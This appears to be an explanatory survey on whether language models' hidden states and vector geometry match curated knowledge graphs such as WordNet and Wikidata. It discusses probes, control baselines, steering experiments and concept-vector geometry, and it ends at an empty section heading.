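# Do language models' internal concepts match curated knowledge graphs?

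## What is a curated knowledge graph, and what would it mean for a model to match one?

A knowledge graph is a set of entities and concepts joined by labelled relations, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile" or "a dog is a mammal". People build curated graphs under agreed rules so that software can look up which kinds of thing exist and how they relate. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a standard tutorial, distinguishes simple statements, which a graph stores as single links, from general ones such as "all capitals are cities", which need a more expressive language. Software can combine the two to derive facts that nobody entered, such as that Santiago is a city.

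Language models, by contrast, learn their concepts by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text, and nobody gives them a list of classes. The idea that text alone could teach meaning goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who argued in the 1950s that words in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) contrasts this tradition with an older one, which treats the meaning of "bachelor" as a set of yes-or-no features (human, male, unmarried). Word vectors learned from text instead give degrees of similarity. A taxonomy, which arranges concepts from general to specific, is closer to the yes-or-no tradition, since a whale is either under "mammal" or not. So it is an open question whether training on text produces anything that corresponds to a taxonomy.

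### What the resources contain

WordNet, which Princeton University released in 1985, is a database of word senses grouped into synsets. Each synset is a set of synonyms with a short definition, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have separate entries. Some of the links between synsets are is-a links, which lead from "poodle" to "dog" and on to "animal". Its continuation, Open English Wordnet, lists 120,564 synsets. McCrae (2025) notes that the hierarchy is complete only for nouns, and proposes a way to connect every verb to one of eight top synsets. Comparisons that need a full hierarchy are therefore safest with nouns.

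Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, is mostly about entities. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. The entry for Marie Curie contains statements that pair a property with a value, such as "occupation" with "physicist" and "occupation" with "chemist". Properties can also have constraints, such as that a territory normally has one capital, but editors treat a violation as a hint that something may need fixing.

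In medicine, the World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which assigns codes to diagnoses so that hospitals and statistical offices count the same things. SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records, is more detailed. Its concepts can have several parents, and many have logical definitions. For example, viral pneumonia is defined as pneumonia caused by a virus.

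Such definitions bring SNOMED CT closer to an ontology, which is a formal account of the classes and relations in a domain, with axioms that specify what may and may not hold.

### What follows from an axiom

The toy graph below borrows its places and people from the Chilean tourism example that runs through Hogan and colleagues' tutorial.

| In the graph | Kind of statement | What follows |
|---|---|---|
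| Capital is-a city; city is-a place | Is-a links between classes | Capital is-a place, because is-a is transitive |
| Santiago is an instance of capital | Class membership | Santiago is also a city and a place |
| Every place has coordinates | Property of a class | Santiago has coordinates, by inheritance |
| Only places have a "founded by" link | Domain axiom | Anything with a founder is a place |
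| "Founded by" points only to persons | Range axiom | Pedro de Valdivia, the founder of Santiago, is a person |
| No place is a person | Disjointness axiom | Nothing belongs to both classes |

Suppose an editor now adds "Santiago was founded by Chile" by mistake. The result depends on how the software treats missing information. Under an open-world reading, a statement missing from the graph may still be true, so the software uses the range axiom to infer that Chile, having founded something, is a person. This causes a contradiction only if the graph also lists Chile as a place, because the disjointness axiom rules out being both. Under a closed-world reading, a statement missing from the graph counts as false, so the software uses the same axiom as a test. It looks for a statement that Chile is a person, finds none, and rejects the new link.

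Hogan and colleagues give the example of a graph with no flight link between Viña del Mar and Arica. Under a closed-world assumption we can conclude that there is no such flight, but under an open-world assumption we can't tell whether there is one. They consider the open-world assumption the better default for large, incomplete graphs, and describe a compromise in which the graph's owner declares part of it complete, such as all flights, and leaves the rest open.

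This matters when experimenters use a graph as an answer key. If they need false statements to compare with true ones, they often take pairs that the graph does not link. They have then adopted a closed-world reading, perhaps without noticing, by treating every missing link as false. Some of the model's "errors" may then be true statements that the graph is missing.

### Where to look in a model

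Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise that vector layer by layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes each revision as adding two contributions to the old vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Because attention mixes in context, "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings", so anyone comparing hidden states with WordNet senses must also choose the sentences in which the words appear.

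In the last step of the computation, the model uses another set of vectors, the unembedding vectors, one for each item in its vocabulary. It scores each item as the next token by taking the inner product of that item's vector with the final hidden state. Unembedding vectors do not change with context, which makes them convenient for studying the geometry of concepts. Such studies look for concept vectors, which are directions in the model's vector space that each represent one concept, such as "animal". They assume that concepts correspond to directions, which Barez and colleagues judge to be a useful approximation with known exceptions.

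Researchers test whether hidden states carry a particular piece of information by training a probe, a small model that predicts a label from the hidden state while the language model stays frozen. The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a taxonomy, the label may be a word's parent class, or a yes or no for a pair of words.

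Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. An encoder E rewrites the hidden state h as a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Standard training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, which researchers name after training by reading the passages that activate it. In a known fault called absorption, a specific feature such as "dog" fires without the general feature "animal", although the is-a link between them in a taxonomy would lead us to expect both.

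### Stating, reading and using

Matching a graph can mean that a model states the graph's relations in its output, and the simplest test is to ask it. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed test that adds up the probabilities a model gives to specific outputs under each broader concept in the hierarchy. An image classifier that divides its probability among poppy, rose and tulip scores high on "flower", while one that divides it between apple and motorcycle shows no such agreement at any nearby level. The method uses outputs as a stand-in for what is inside the model, which it does not examine directly.

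The claim can also mean that a probe can read the relation from the model's hidden states. This is evidence that the hidden states contain information about the relation, but it doesn't show whether later computation uses that information. Barez and colleagues warn that a hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing, or that the probe may have picked up something else correlated with the label.

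The most demanding meaning of a match is that the model uses the representation when it answers. Testing this requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the hidden state's component along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether the model's answers change. In activation patching, they copy the relevant component from the model's run on one input into its run on another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

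Suppose researchers test an imaginary model on the link "whale is-a mammal". The model answers yes when asked whether a whale is a mammal, and a probe that never saw "whale" in training predicts "mammal" from the model's hidden state. The model therefore passes the tests of stating and reading. But when a researcher deletes the mammal direction and asks whether whales produce milk, the model still answers yes. It may have learned "whales produce milk" as a separate fact, so the test gives no evidence that it uses the link. An invented animal would make a better test, because a model told only that a "dax" is a mammal would have no stored fact about daxes and milk. A model can also fail to state a link that a probe can read, for example by calling the whale a fish during a conversation about fishing.

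The model may use the class even if it still answers yes after the deletion. Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information in several places, and that deletion can leave traces or damage neighbouring concepts. In patching, the researcher must choose the layer and the token position, and a poor choice can hide a real effect. Still, a positive result from an intervention is evidence that the model uses the information, which probe accuracy, however high, cannot provide.

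### Why a score needs a control

The simplest control is the chance level. If half of the test pairs are true is-a links, guessing scores 50%. But in a whole taxonomy, almost every pair of concepts is unrelated, so a probe that always answers "no" would be right nearly every time.

Another baseline comes from shuffling the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome? (2021)* includes a test of whether a probe can tell which countries share a border. It randomly shuffles the answers, retrains the probe on them, and averages the accuracy over ten repetitions. Only accuracy above that average is evidence that the model encodes which countries share a border.

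A harder problem is that a probe is itself trained, so a high score may show that the probe has learned the task rather than that the representation contains linguistic structure. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed for all its occurrences, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They called the gap between real and random accuracy selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's selectivity was therefore 26.0 points, against 4.5 for the other, which makes its accuracy much stronger evidence that the representation contains the structure.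 The linear probe was also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but clearly more selective on the second.

Random labels are an imperfect test of a probing method. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* reports that one method reached 74.48% on a control task with random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the control task's assumption that representations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. Each word keeps the same random label throughout the task, so the label depends on the word's identity, which hidden states do encode.

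For taxonomies, a more direct defence against memorising is to keep the training and test concepts separate. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, did this with WordNet. If "house" was in the training set, neither the concept nor its synonyms appeared in the test set. They also balanced, where they could, how often each concept served as parent and as child, because a probe might otherwise learn that "animal" is usually a parent and ignore the other word. When they replaced the models' vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance for their balanced pairs, so the probe had learned something from the models' vectors. They added that the models might not rely on that information for language tasks.

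The best control differs from study to study because it has to remove whatever shortcut the data allows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis still beat that control. In a test of is-a links, the comparable shortcut might be word frequency, since general terms such as "animal" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "chihuahua". Shuffling parents only among equally common words would control for frequency.

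### A graph has a purpose

Controls protect against giving a model too much credit, but comparing it with a curated graph can also give it too little. Botanists class the tomato as a fruit because it develops from a flower's ovary and contains seeds. Cooks class it as a vegetable because of its taste and the foods they serve it with, and the US Supreme Court did the same in 1893 for import duties. A model that answers "vegetable" disagrees with a botanical taxonomy but agrees with a recipe database, so whether the answer is an error depends on the purpose of the question.

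Medical classifications involve the same kind of choice. Pulmonary tuberculosis and viral pneumonia are both lung infections, but ICD-10 files tuberculosis under infectious diseases and viral pneumonia under diseases of the respiratory system. A classification meant for counting needs one main place for each case, so its makers had to choose. A model that grouped the two diseases together would differ from ICD-10, but there are good medical reasons for that grouping.

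Boggust and colleagues defend curated graphs as useful proxies for human knowledge because they record what a community has agreed on, even if no individual's concepts fit them exactly. That seems right, provided one examines each mismatch individually. One image classifier they studied tended to group objects by colour, where the reference hierarchy grouped them by biology and use. Grouping by colour is a defect in a system meant to recognise species but might be harmless in one that sorts pictures by appearance. Published graphs also contain plain mistakes, so a mismatch may be due to an error in the graph. When an institution has already fixed the purpose, its official definition applies. If a hospital must report its cases under ICD, for example, a model that files a case by some other principle is wrong for that task, even if its grouping is medically sensible.

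## Can a curated hierarchy be read from a model's hidden states?

The accuracy of the first probes for WordNet's is-a links depended heavily on which words were in their training data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues on BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. The probe's accuracy was above 90% when its training data included the more specific word of a pair, such as "robin", but fell below 60%, close to guessing, when the data included neither word.

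In 2021, Aspillaga and colleagues compared nine models by training a probe, a small non-linear network, to predict from a model's vectors whether one concept is a kind of another. They kept training and test concepts separate. The oldest models, Word2Vec and GloVe, give every word one fixed vector, while newer ones such as BERT and GPT-2 adapt the vector to the sentence. Each test used a concept, one of its ancestors in WordNet and an unrelated concept, for example "poodle", "animal" and "lamp". Of the six ordered pairs these make, only "poodle is-a animal" is true, so the probe also had to get the direction right. Its F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of true links it finds. The score ranged from 0.77 with Word2Vec to 0.84 with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, so the fixed vectors did almost as well as the newer ones.

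They then tried to rebuild part of the taxonomy from 46 concepts that the probe had not seen. An algorithm used the probe's score for every ordered pair of concepts to look for the best tree in which each concept except the root had exactly one parent. They measured how far each result was from WordNet by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. BERT's trees were closest, at 49 changes on average, and Word2Vec's were furthest, at 59. Even 49 changes is a lot for a tree of 46 concepts. The rebuilt trees had the main categories but missed many of the finer relations.

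Scores also fell as concepts became more specific. The hardest category was "taxonomic group", which includes the names of biological genera and families. GPT-2 scored 0.30 on this category, compared with 0.82 on social groups. Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the surrounding text was the cause, because swapping the name of one such group for another often leaves a plausible sentence.

They concluded that the models do not encode WordNet's structure linearly, because linear probes failed to recover it in their tests. That conclusion now looks too strong. Cao and colleagues describe a study from the same year, by Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček, in which a linear probe used about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors to predict the depth of words in WordNet and the distances between them. That result held only for words in the same sentence, but later work has found linear structure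 more widely.

### Aligning a whole vector space with Wikidata

A probe of this kind classifies one pair at a time. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared whole vector spaces instead. It used three knowledge-graph embeddings of Wikidata (BigGraph, TransE and ComplEx). These are sets of vectors that an algorithm computes from the graph's links, so that an entity's position reflects what it is connected to. The comparison covered about 20,000 common English words that had vectors in both the Wikidata embeddings and the language models.

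Their main method was Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation and rescaling that best align one set of points with another. If M holds the model's word vectors and G the graph's, it minimises ‖ΩM − G‖², where Ω = sA, s is a positive number and A is a rotation or reflection. Because Ω cannot bend the space or stretch it unevenly, a good fit means the two sets of points already had a similar shape. They fitted Ω on 80% of the words, applied it to the remaining 4,000, and checked whether each word's entity was among the 50 points in the graph's space nearest to the word's mapped vector.

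For OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 and the TransE vectors, this was true for 65% of words, compared with 1.25% by chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, but size was a poor guide across families. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, reached 51%, while the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reached only 24%. Words with a single meaning were easier to match than words with four or more, as expected, since a model has one vector for a word where Wikidata has several entities.

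The result also depended on how the researchers turned Wikidata into vectors. With the same language model, ada-002, the score was 65% for TransE, 48% for ComplEx and 28% for BigGraph, so no single number expresses how well the model matches Wikidata. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that their results settle the debate over whether language models understand language in a non-trivial sense, but the measure seems too coarse for that. A word scores a hit if it lands in the right neighbourhood, so "dog" could score one by landing among wolves, cats and leashes, even if nothing in the space indicated that a dog is a kind of animal but is only associated with leashes.

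### From child to parent in one linear step

Evan Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map can often approximate how a model gets from a subject to an object for a single relation, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" for "plays". In a more direct test, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted such a map to obtain concept vectors, which classified concepts better than standard probes did.

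*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extended this to hierarchies. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses a separate map for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy. Earlier work on the geometry of hierarchies used unembedding vectors, so it only covered concepts with single-token names. The new method also handles longer names such as "Babe Ruth".

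Take the link from Osaka to Japan in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The child's vector s is the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" in layer 12. The parent's vector o is the average of the hidden states for "Japan" in layer 21. The model's own computation F leads from the first to the second, and it is not linear. But one can calculate its Jacobian, ∂F/∂s, a table of how much each entry of o changes when one slightly changes each entry of s. Sakata and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over eight example pairs to get a matrix W, and averaged the matching offset to get b. This gives the linear approximation

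R(s) = Ws + b.

The next step is to run the map backwards. An exact inverse would magnify noise in directions that W nearly flattens, so they used a low-rank pseudo-inverse W†, which keeps only the k directions in which W has the strongest effect. The concept vector for Japan is then the average of W†(o − b) over the examples whose parent is Japan, scaled to length one. It points in the direction that a child's hidden state should have if the model is to arrive at "Japan". To classify a new child with hidden state a, the method takes the inner product of a with every parent's concept vector v and picks the largest:

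predicted parent = argmax over c of v_c · a.

The matrix W comes from the model's own derivatives on only eight examples, rather than from a classifier fitted to many labelled pairs. The main worry about the probes in the early studies was that they could learn the taxonomy themselves, and this method has much less room to do so. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that context shifts each concept in its own direction, so a single vector per parent is still a simplification.

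### What the method recovers

Sakata and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) on five subject areas. Locations followed the United Nations' world regions, organisms followed the Linnaean system, and research topics came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. For persons and organisations, they had GPT-5 propose entries and kept those that exist in Wikidata, because some Wikidata categories have names that people rarely use. High scores in those two areas are therefore stronger evidence that the models' concepts match everyday categories than that they match Wikidata's class hierarchy.

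They split each hierarchy near the top. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the method had to place Osaka in Japan though neither was in the training data. One baseline, input averaging, used the mean of the children's vectors as the parent's concept vector. Another was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. An SVM can predict only parents that appear in its training data, so they included some of the test data in its training, which gave it an advantage.

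The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy. "Steering" is the share of interventions that succeeded, which the paper calls "causality". The last two columns come from a second run with simpler prompts.

| Subject area | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, linear encoding | Steering, linear encoding | Accuracy, simpler prompts | Steering, simpler prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
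| Locations | 55% | 68% | 67% | 71% | 84% |
| Research topics | 36% | 52% | 35% | 59% | 57% |
| Persons | 63% | 89% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Organisations | 72% | 93% | 57% | 98% | 87% |
| Organisms | 55% | 72% | 57% | 78% | 80% |

The method was more accurate than both baselines in every area. Differences between areas are hard to interpret because the number of possible parents varies. Sakata and colleagues also varied k, the number of directions kept in W†, and found that scores peaked at about 150 to 250. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was 160 out of 4,096. The hidden states of these models have between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions, so the information the method uses occupies a small part of the space.

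### The facts that the test leaves out

Sakata and colleagues first removed every link that the model could not already state. They showed the model a child and five possible parents, and kept the link only if it chose the right one. This makes sense because if a model has never learned that Leping is a city in China, failing to find "China" in its hidden state doesn't show how it represents what it does know.

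For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter kept about 90% of the locations at the lowest level (25,037 of 27,971) but only 44% of the research topics (1,959 of 4,464). The 52% accuracy for research topics applies only to links that passed the filter, so the share of the whole OpenAlex hierarchy readable from the model is probably lower.

The filter also keeps some links that the model got right by chance. If the model had learned the answers for 30% of the topics and picked at random among the five options for the rest, it would get 44% right, and almost a third of the links kept would be correct only by chance. Real models do not pick at random, but some of the low accuracy on research topics may come from links that the model never learned.

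### Steering Paris into Germany

To find out whether the model uses the concept vectors, Sakata and colleagues changed them while the model was answering. Given "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". At every layer, the hidden state h at the last token of the child's name became

h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

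where β sets the strength of the push. They counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". In one successful case, the model moved the baseball player Hank Aaron to "soccer player". In a failed one, the basketball player LeBron James did not become a tennis player.

In the main experiment, steering worked less often than reading in all five areas, although the two were almost equal for locations. A correct reading only requires the right parent's vector to score higher than the others. Successful steering also requires the later layers to respond to that vector, and they may not respond to it or may draw on the same information from elsewhere. For instance, the intervention edits only the last token of a name, leaving the earlier tokens of "LeBron James" unchanged. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map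 on one subject area and applied it to another, reading accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering became much less effective and almost never worked for some pairs of areas.

The gap between reading and steering also depends heavily on the prompt. The main experiment used the filter's multiple-choice format, with instructions and a list of options. With simple prompts such as "Osaka is part of", steering succeeded more often than reading in three of the five areas. But steering also became easier for the crude baseline, input averaging, which rose from 10% to 70% for persons. A steering score therefore means little without a baseline from the same prompt.

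Research topics had the lowest steering score, 35%. One likely reason is that their concept vectors were poor, since they also gave the lowest accuracy. The scoring rule may also have lowered the score, because it uses the probability of the least likely token in a name, and names such as "Computer Science" take several tokens. The hierarchy of research topics is also more a matter of convention than the hierarchy in geography. For the topic "Information Retrieval and Search Behavior", the method correctly read "Information Systems" and "Computer Science" but then "Social Sciences", where OpenAlex has "Physical Sciences". People who study how users search for information might not agree with OpenAlex's classification.

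The gap between accuracy and steering was largest in Qwen3 14B, the biggest model. On organisms that all four models had passed, its accuracy was 80%, but steering worked only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its answers may not be linear. Simpler prompts raised its steering score for organisms to 47%, so the prompt format explains at least some of the gap.

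The steering test changes a concept's parent and then checks only whether the model reports the new parent. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model draws conclusions from class membership, such as inferring that Parisians vote in German elections once it places Paris in Germany.

### The dolphin that was also a fish

For "dolphin", the method correctly gave the parent as Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but at the next level up it gave "fish" instead of "mammal". These answers contradict each other, because every cetacean is a mammal and no mammal is a fish. The method can produce such contradictions because it uses a separate map for each level and doesn't require the answers to agree. The accuracy score averages over levels, so it counts the first answer as correct and adds no penalty for the contradiction.

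The dolphin link had passed the filter, so Llama 3.1 8B had picked "mammal" when given the options. The error therefore arose in reading the parent from the hidden state, and is not evidence that the model takes dolphins for fish. It may reflect something real about the hidden state, since dolphins have fins and live in the sea, and texts about them share many words with texts about fish. Or the map for that level may be a poor approximation. In either case, parents that can be read with good accuracy at each level need not form a consistent hierarchy.

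Sakata and colleagues find a common overall shape across subject areas. In each area, the concept vectors form clusters that correspond to branches, such as Africa and Asia, and within a branch they separate by depth. The shapes were compared using a topological measure, which records how clusters and loops appear as one joins points at growing distances. By this measure, the average distance was 1.88 between hierarchical areas and 4.87 between those areas and ordinary text such as film reviews. Sakata and colleagues call the similarity between hierarchical areas their main result. However, the vectors for those areas had gone through the inverse map and averaging, while those for ordinary text were nouns' hidden states taken directly from the model. Some of the difference may come from this processing rather than from hierarchy.

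### A taxonomy planted in the training text

All these methods need labelled examples of the hierarchy they look for. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this by training existing models on a taxonomy they invented. They arranged eight entities with made-up names in a tree with three levels of branching, and gave each category its own made-up properties. They then trained the models further on ordinary text mixed with sentences about which entity has which property. These sentences never mentioned the categories.

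Afterwards, the researchers grouped the entities' hidden states by similarity, using an algorithm that had no access to the tree. The grouping reproduced the tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and came close for the smaller Pythia 160M. It did not reproduce the tree for either model before the extra training. After learning a new property of one entity, the models also assigned it a higher probability for that entity's nearest relative in the tree than for more distant ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties.

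This is good evidence that predicting text can produce a hierarchy in the hidden states, and that the hierarchy comes from overlapping properties. But the planted tree was tiny and perfectly regular, and entities in the same category always had more in common than entities in different ones. That isn't always true in real text, as the dolphin example shows. The effect also faded once the planted sentences stopped, and larger models showed less of it when given the same number of sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can more easily memorise each fact separately.

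Models can also represent trees that appear only in a prompt. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial trees to navigate and used linear probes to find the directions that encode depth and distance. Removing those directions hurt performance on the task. They found similar but weaker structure when models worked through mathematical problems.

### Do the relations behave as they should?

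Relations in a knowledge graph have logical properties. The is-a relation is transitive. It is also asymmetric, since a robin is a kind of bird but a bird is not a kind of robin. Synonymy is symmetric, so if "coach" can mean "bus", then "bus" can mean "coach".

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes to classify word pairs as unrelated or as having one of four WordNet relations. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at the best layer was 75% when the second word was the more general one (dog, animal), 84% when it was the more specific one (dog, beagle), 74% for synonyms and 98% for antonyms. Random guessing among the five labels would score 20%. Both words appeared in one sentence, such as "The word dog relates to animal", so the model could compute the relation while processing it. The probe may have detected the result of that computation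 rather than a relation already present in the positions of the two words. Diera and Scherp also removed and inserted features, but they measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's answers.

Cao and colleagues set a harder test. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked each word's WordNet sense, and always drew the two words of a pair from different sentences. Their probe computes a score for each relation r from the two words' vectors e_w and e_v,

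z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v,

and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a given word w, this amounts to asking whether its parents lie in one region of the space, its parts in another, and so on. No word appeared in both training and test data. The researchers also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score, so that zero means no better than random vectors.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best average of the three language models tested. The third and fourth columns give scores after the subtraction. The third is the F1 score for recognising the relation. The fourth is the share of pairs the probe got right in both orders, for instance "more general" for robin and bird and "more specific" for bird and robin.

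| Second word is ... | Example | Recognises the relation | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general | robin, bird | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| More specific | bird, robin | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| The whole | leg, body | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| A part | body, leg | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| A synonym | coach, bus | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| An antonym | day, night | 0.15 | 0.05 |

These scores are much lower than those of Linear Hierarchical Encoding for the same model, but the tasks differ. Sakata and colleagues fix the relation and ask which parent is correct, while Cao and colleagues name two words and ask how they are related, if at all. A model's hidden state for Osaka could be close to the direction for "part of Japan" even if its hidden states don't separate parts from synonyms in general. The main scores in the newer study also come from the final layer, whereas Diera and Scherp found most of the signal in the middle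 layers.

Direction was clearest for is-a links, though still weak. Before the subtraction, the probe was right in both orders for about a quarter of the pairs. It could fail this test either by getting the direction wrong or by not detecting the relation at all. Symmetry was almost absent for synonyms. For antonyms, fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word, did better than all three language models. Cao and colleagues think this is because whether two words are opposites depends on the particular words as well as their meanings.

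To test transitivity, they trained the probe only on direct links and evaluated it on indirect ones. The score for Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 0.10 for chains of two to six links, declined for longer ones, and at nine links was mostly no better than with random vectors. In 2022, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng had found that when a probe on BERT recognised both steps of a chain, it also recognised the indirect link about 80% of the time. But Lin and Ng's training data contained indirect links, so the probe could learn what such links look like.

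Cao and colleagues attribute the decline to the contexts in which words appear. Sentences about gyms resemble sentences about buildings but have little in common with sentences about objects in general, although a gym is also an object. The evidence for "is-a" in the hidden states seems to depend on this similarity, which decreases as the terms become more general, even though every link in an ontology's chain is equally certain. A model might still get long chains right by reasoning through them when asked, but a probe on two separate words cannot detect this.

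## Does the geometry of concept vectors show that a model has learned the hierarchy?

A probe tests one link at a time, while other research looks for a geometric pattern that a whole taxonomy should leave in a model's vectors. Finding the pattern would be strong evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy, if nothing else could produce it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) predicts that certain differences between concept vectors are at right angles to others, and reports finding this pattern in two models. The paper uses unembedding vectors rather than hidden states.

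### A vector for "animal"

Park and colleagues start from the premise that adding the vector for "animal" to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely as the next token, without favouring dogs over cats or mammals over birds. A vector that did favour some animals would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

The score of a word y is the inner product of the hidden state and the word's unembedding vector g(y). Let u be a unit vector in the direction for "animal". Adding u to the hidden state changes the score of y by u·g(y). The odds between "dog" and "cat" stay the same only if both scores change equally, so the requirement means that u·g(y) must be the same number b for every animal word. It must also have a single value across all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. Park and colleagues then define the concept vector ℓ_animal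 as the vector with direction u and length b.

No trained model will meet these conditions exactly, so they estimate the vectors in two steps. The first is whitening, which replaces each raw unembedding vector γ(y) with

g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Whitening moves the centre of the vocabulary to zero and rescales the space so that words vary equally in every direction. The model's predictions do not change, provided that one rescales the hidden states to match.

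In the second step, they collect all the words that WordNet lists under "animal", at any depth. If m and C are the mean and covariance of those words' whitened vectors, the estimate is

u = C†m / ‖C†m‖,  ℓ_animal = (u·m) u.

Here C† is a pseudo-inverse of C, which gives more weight to directions along which the animal words vary less. The plain average m could also serve as a concept vector, but the projections of animal words onto it vary more.

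### The predicted right angle

A mammal is as much an animal as any other animal is. The vector for "mammal" should therefore extend exactly as far in the animal direction as the animal vector itself, which means that ℓ_mammal·ℓ_animal = ‖ℓ_animal‖². Rearranging gives

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". In two dimensions, for example, the vectors could be (2, 0) for "animal", (2, 1) for "mammal" and (2, −1) for "bird". Moving from "bird" to "mammal" changes only the second number, so the "animal" component stays the same.

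Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any vectors that meet their definition. They also represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, a shape whose corners are the concept vectors. With three alternatives, the polytope is a triangle.

### What they found in Gemma and Llama

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. Its vectors have 2,048 dimensions and its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues kept every WordNet synset with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. They repeated the noun experiments on Llama 3 8B and got similar results.

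For each synset, they calculated the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted, so this difference was nearly at a right angle to the parent vector. They compared this with two baselines. When they replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from zero. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which removes any connection between a word's vector and its meaning, the cosine stayed close to zero.

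The second result was a problem for their claim, since shuffled vectors contain no hierarchy. They therefore re-estimated the concept vectors, using a separate random sample of 70% of the words for each synset. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. They concluded that the right angles do reflect meaning.

### Why a random parent is a weak baseline

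The random-parent baseline looks convincing because its cosines are so far from zero, but simple geometry explains them. Let c be the child's vector and r the vector of an unrelated concept. The cosine is

(c·r − ‖r‖²) / (‖c − r‖ ‖r‖).

Subtracting an unrelated vector r from a child's vector c produces a vector that points partly away from r. Unrelated vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so c·r is close to zero. If both vectors have length L, then c − r has length √2 L, and its cosine with r is −L² / (√2 L²), or about −0.71. If c is twice as long as r, the cosine is still about −0.45.

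The gap between true and random parents does not depend on what the model has learned. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, attributing the gap largely to the random parent's vector having a nonzero length. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the hierarchy.

### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

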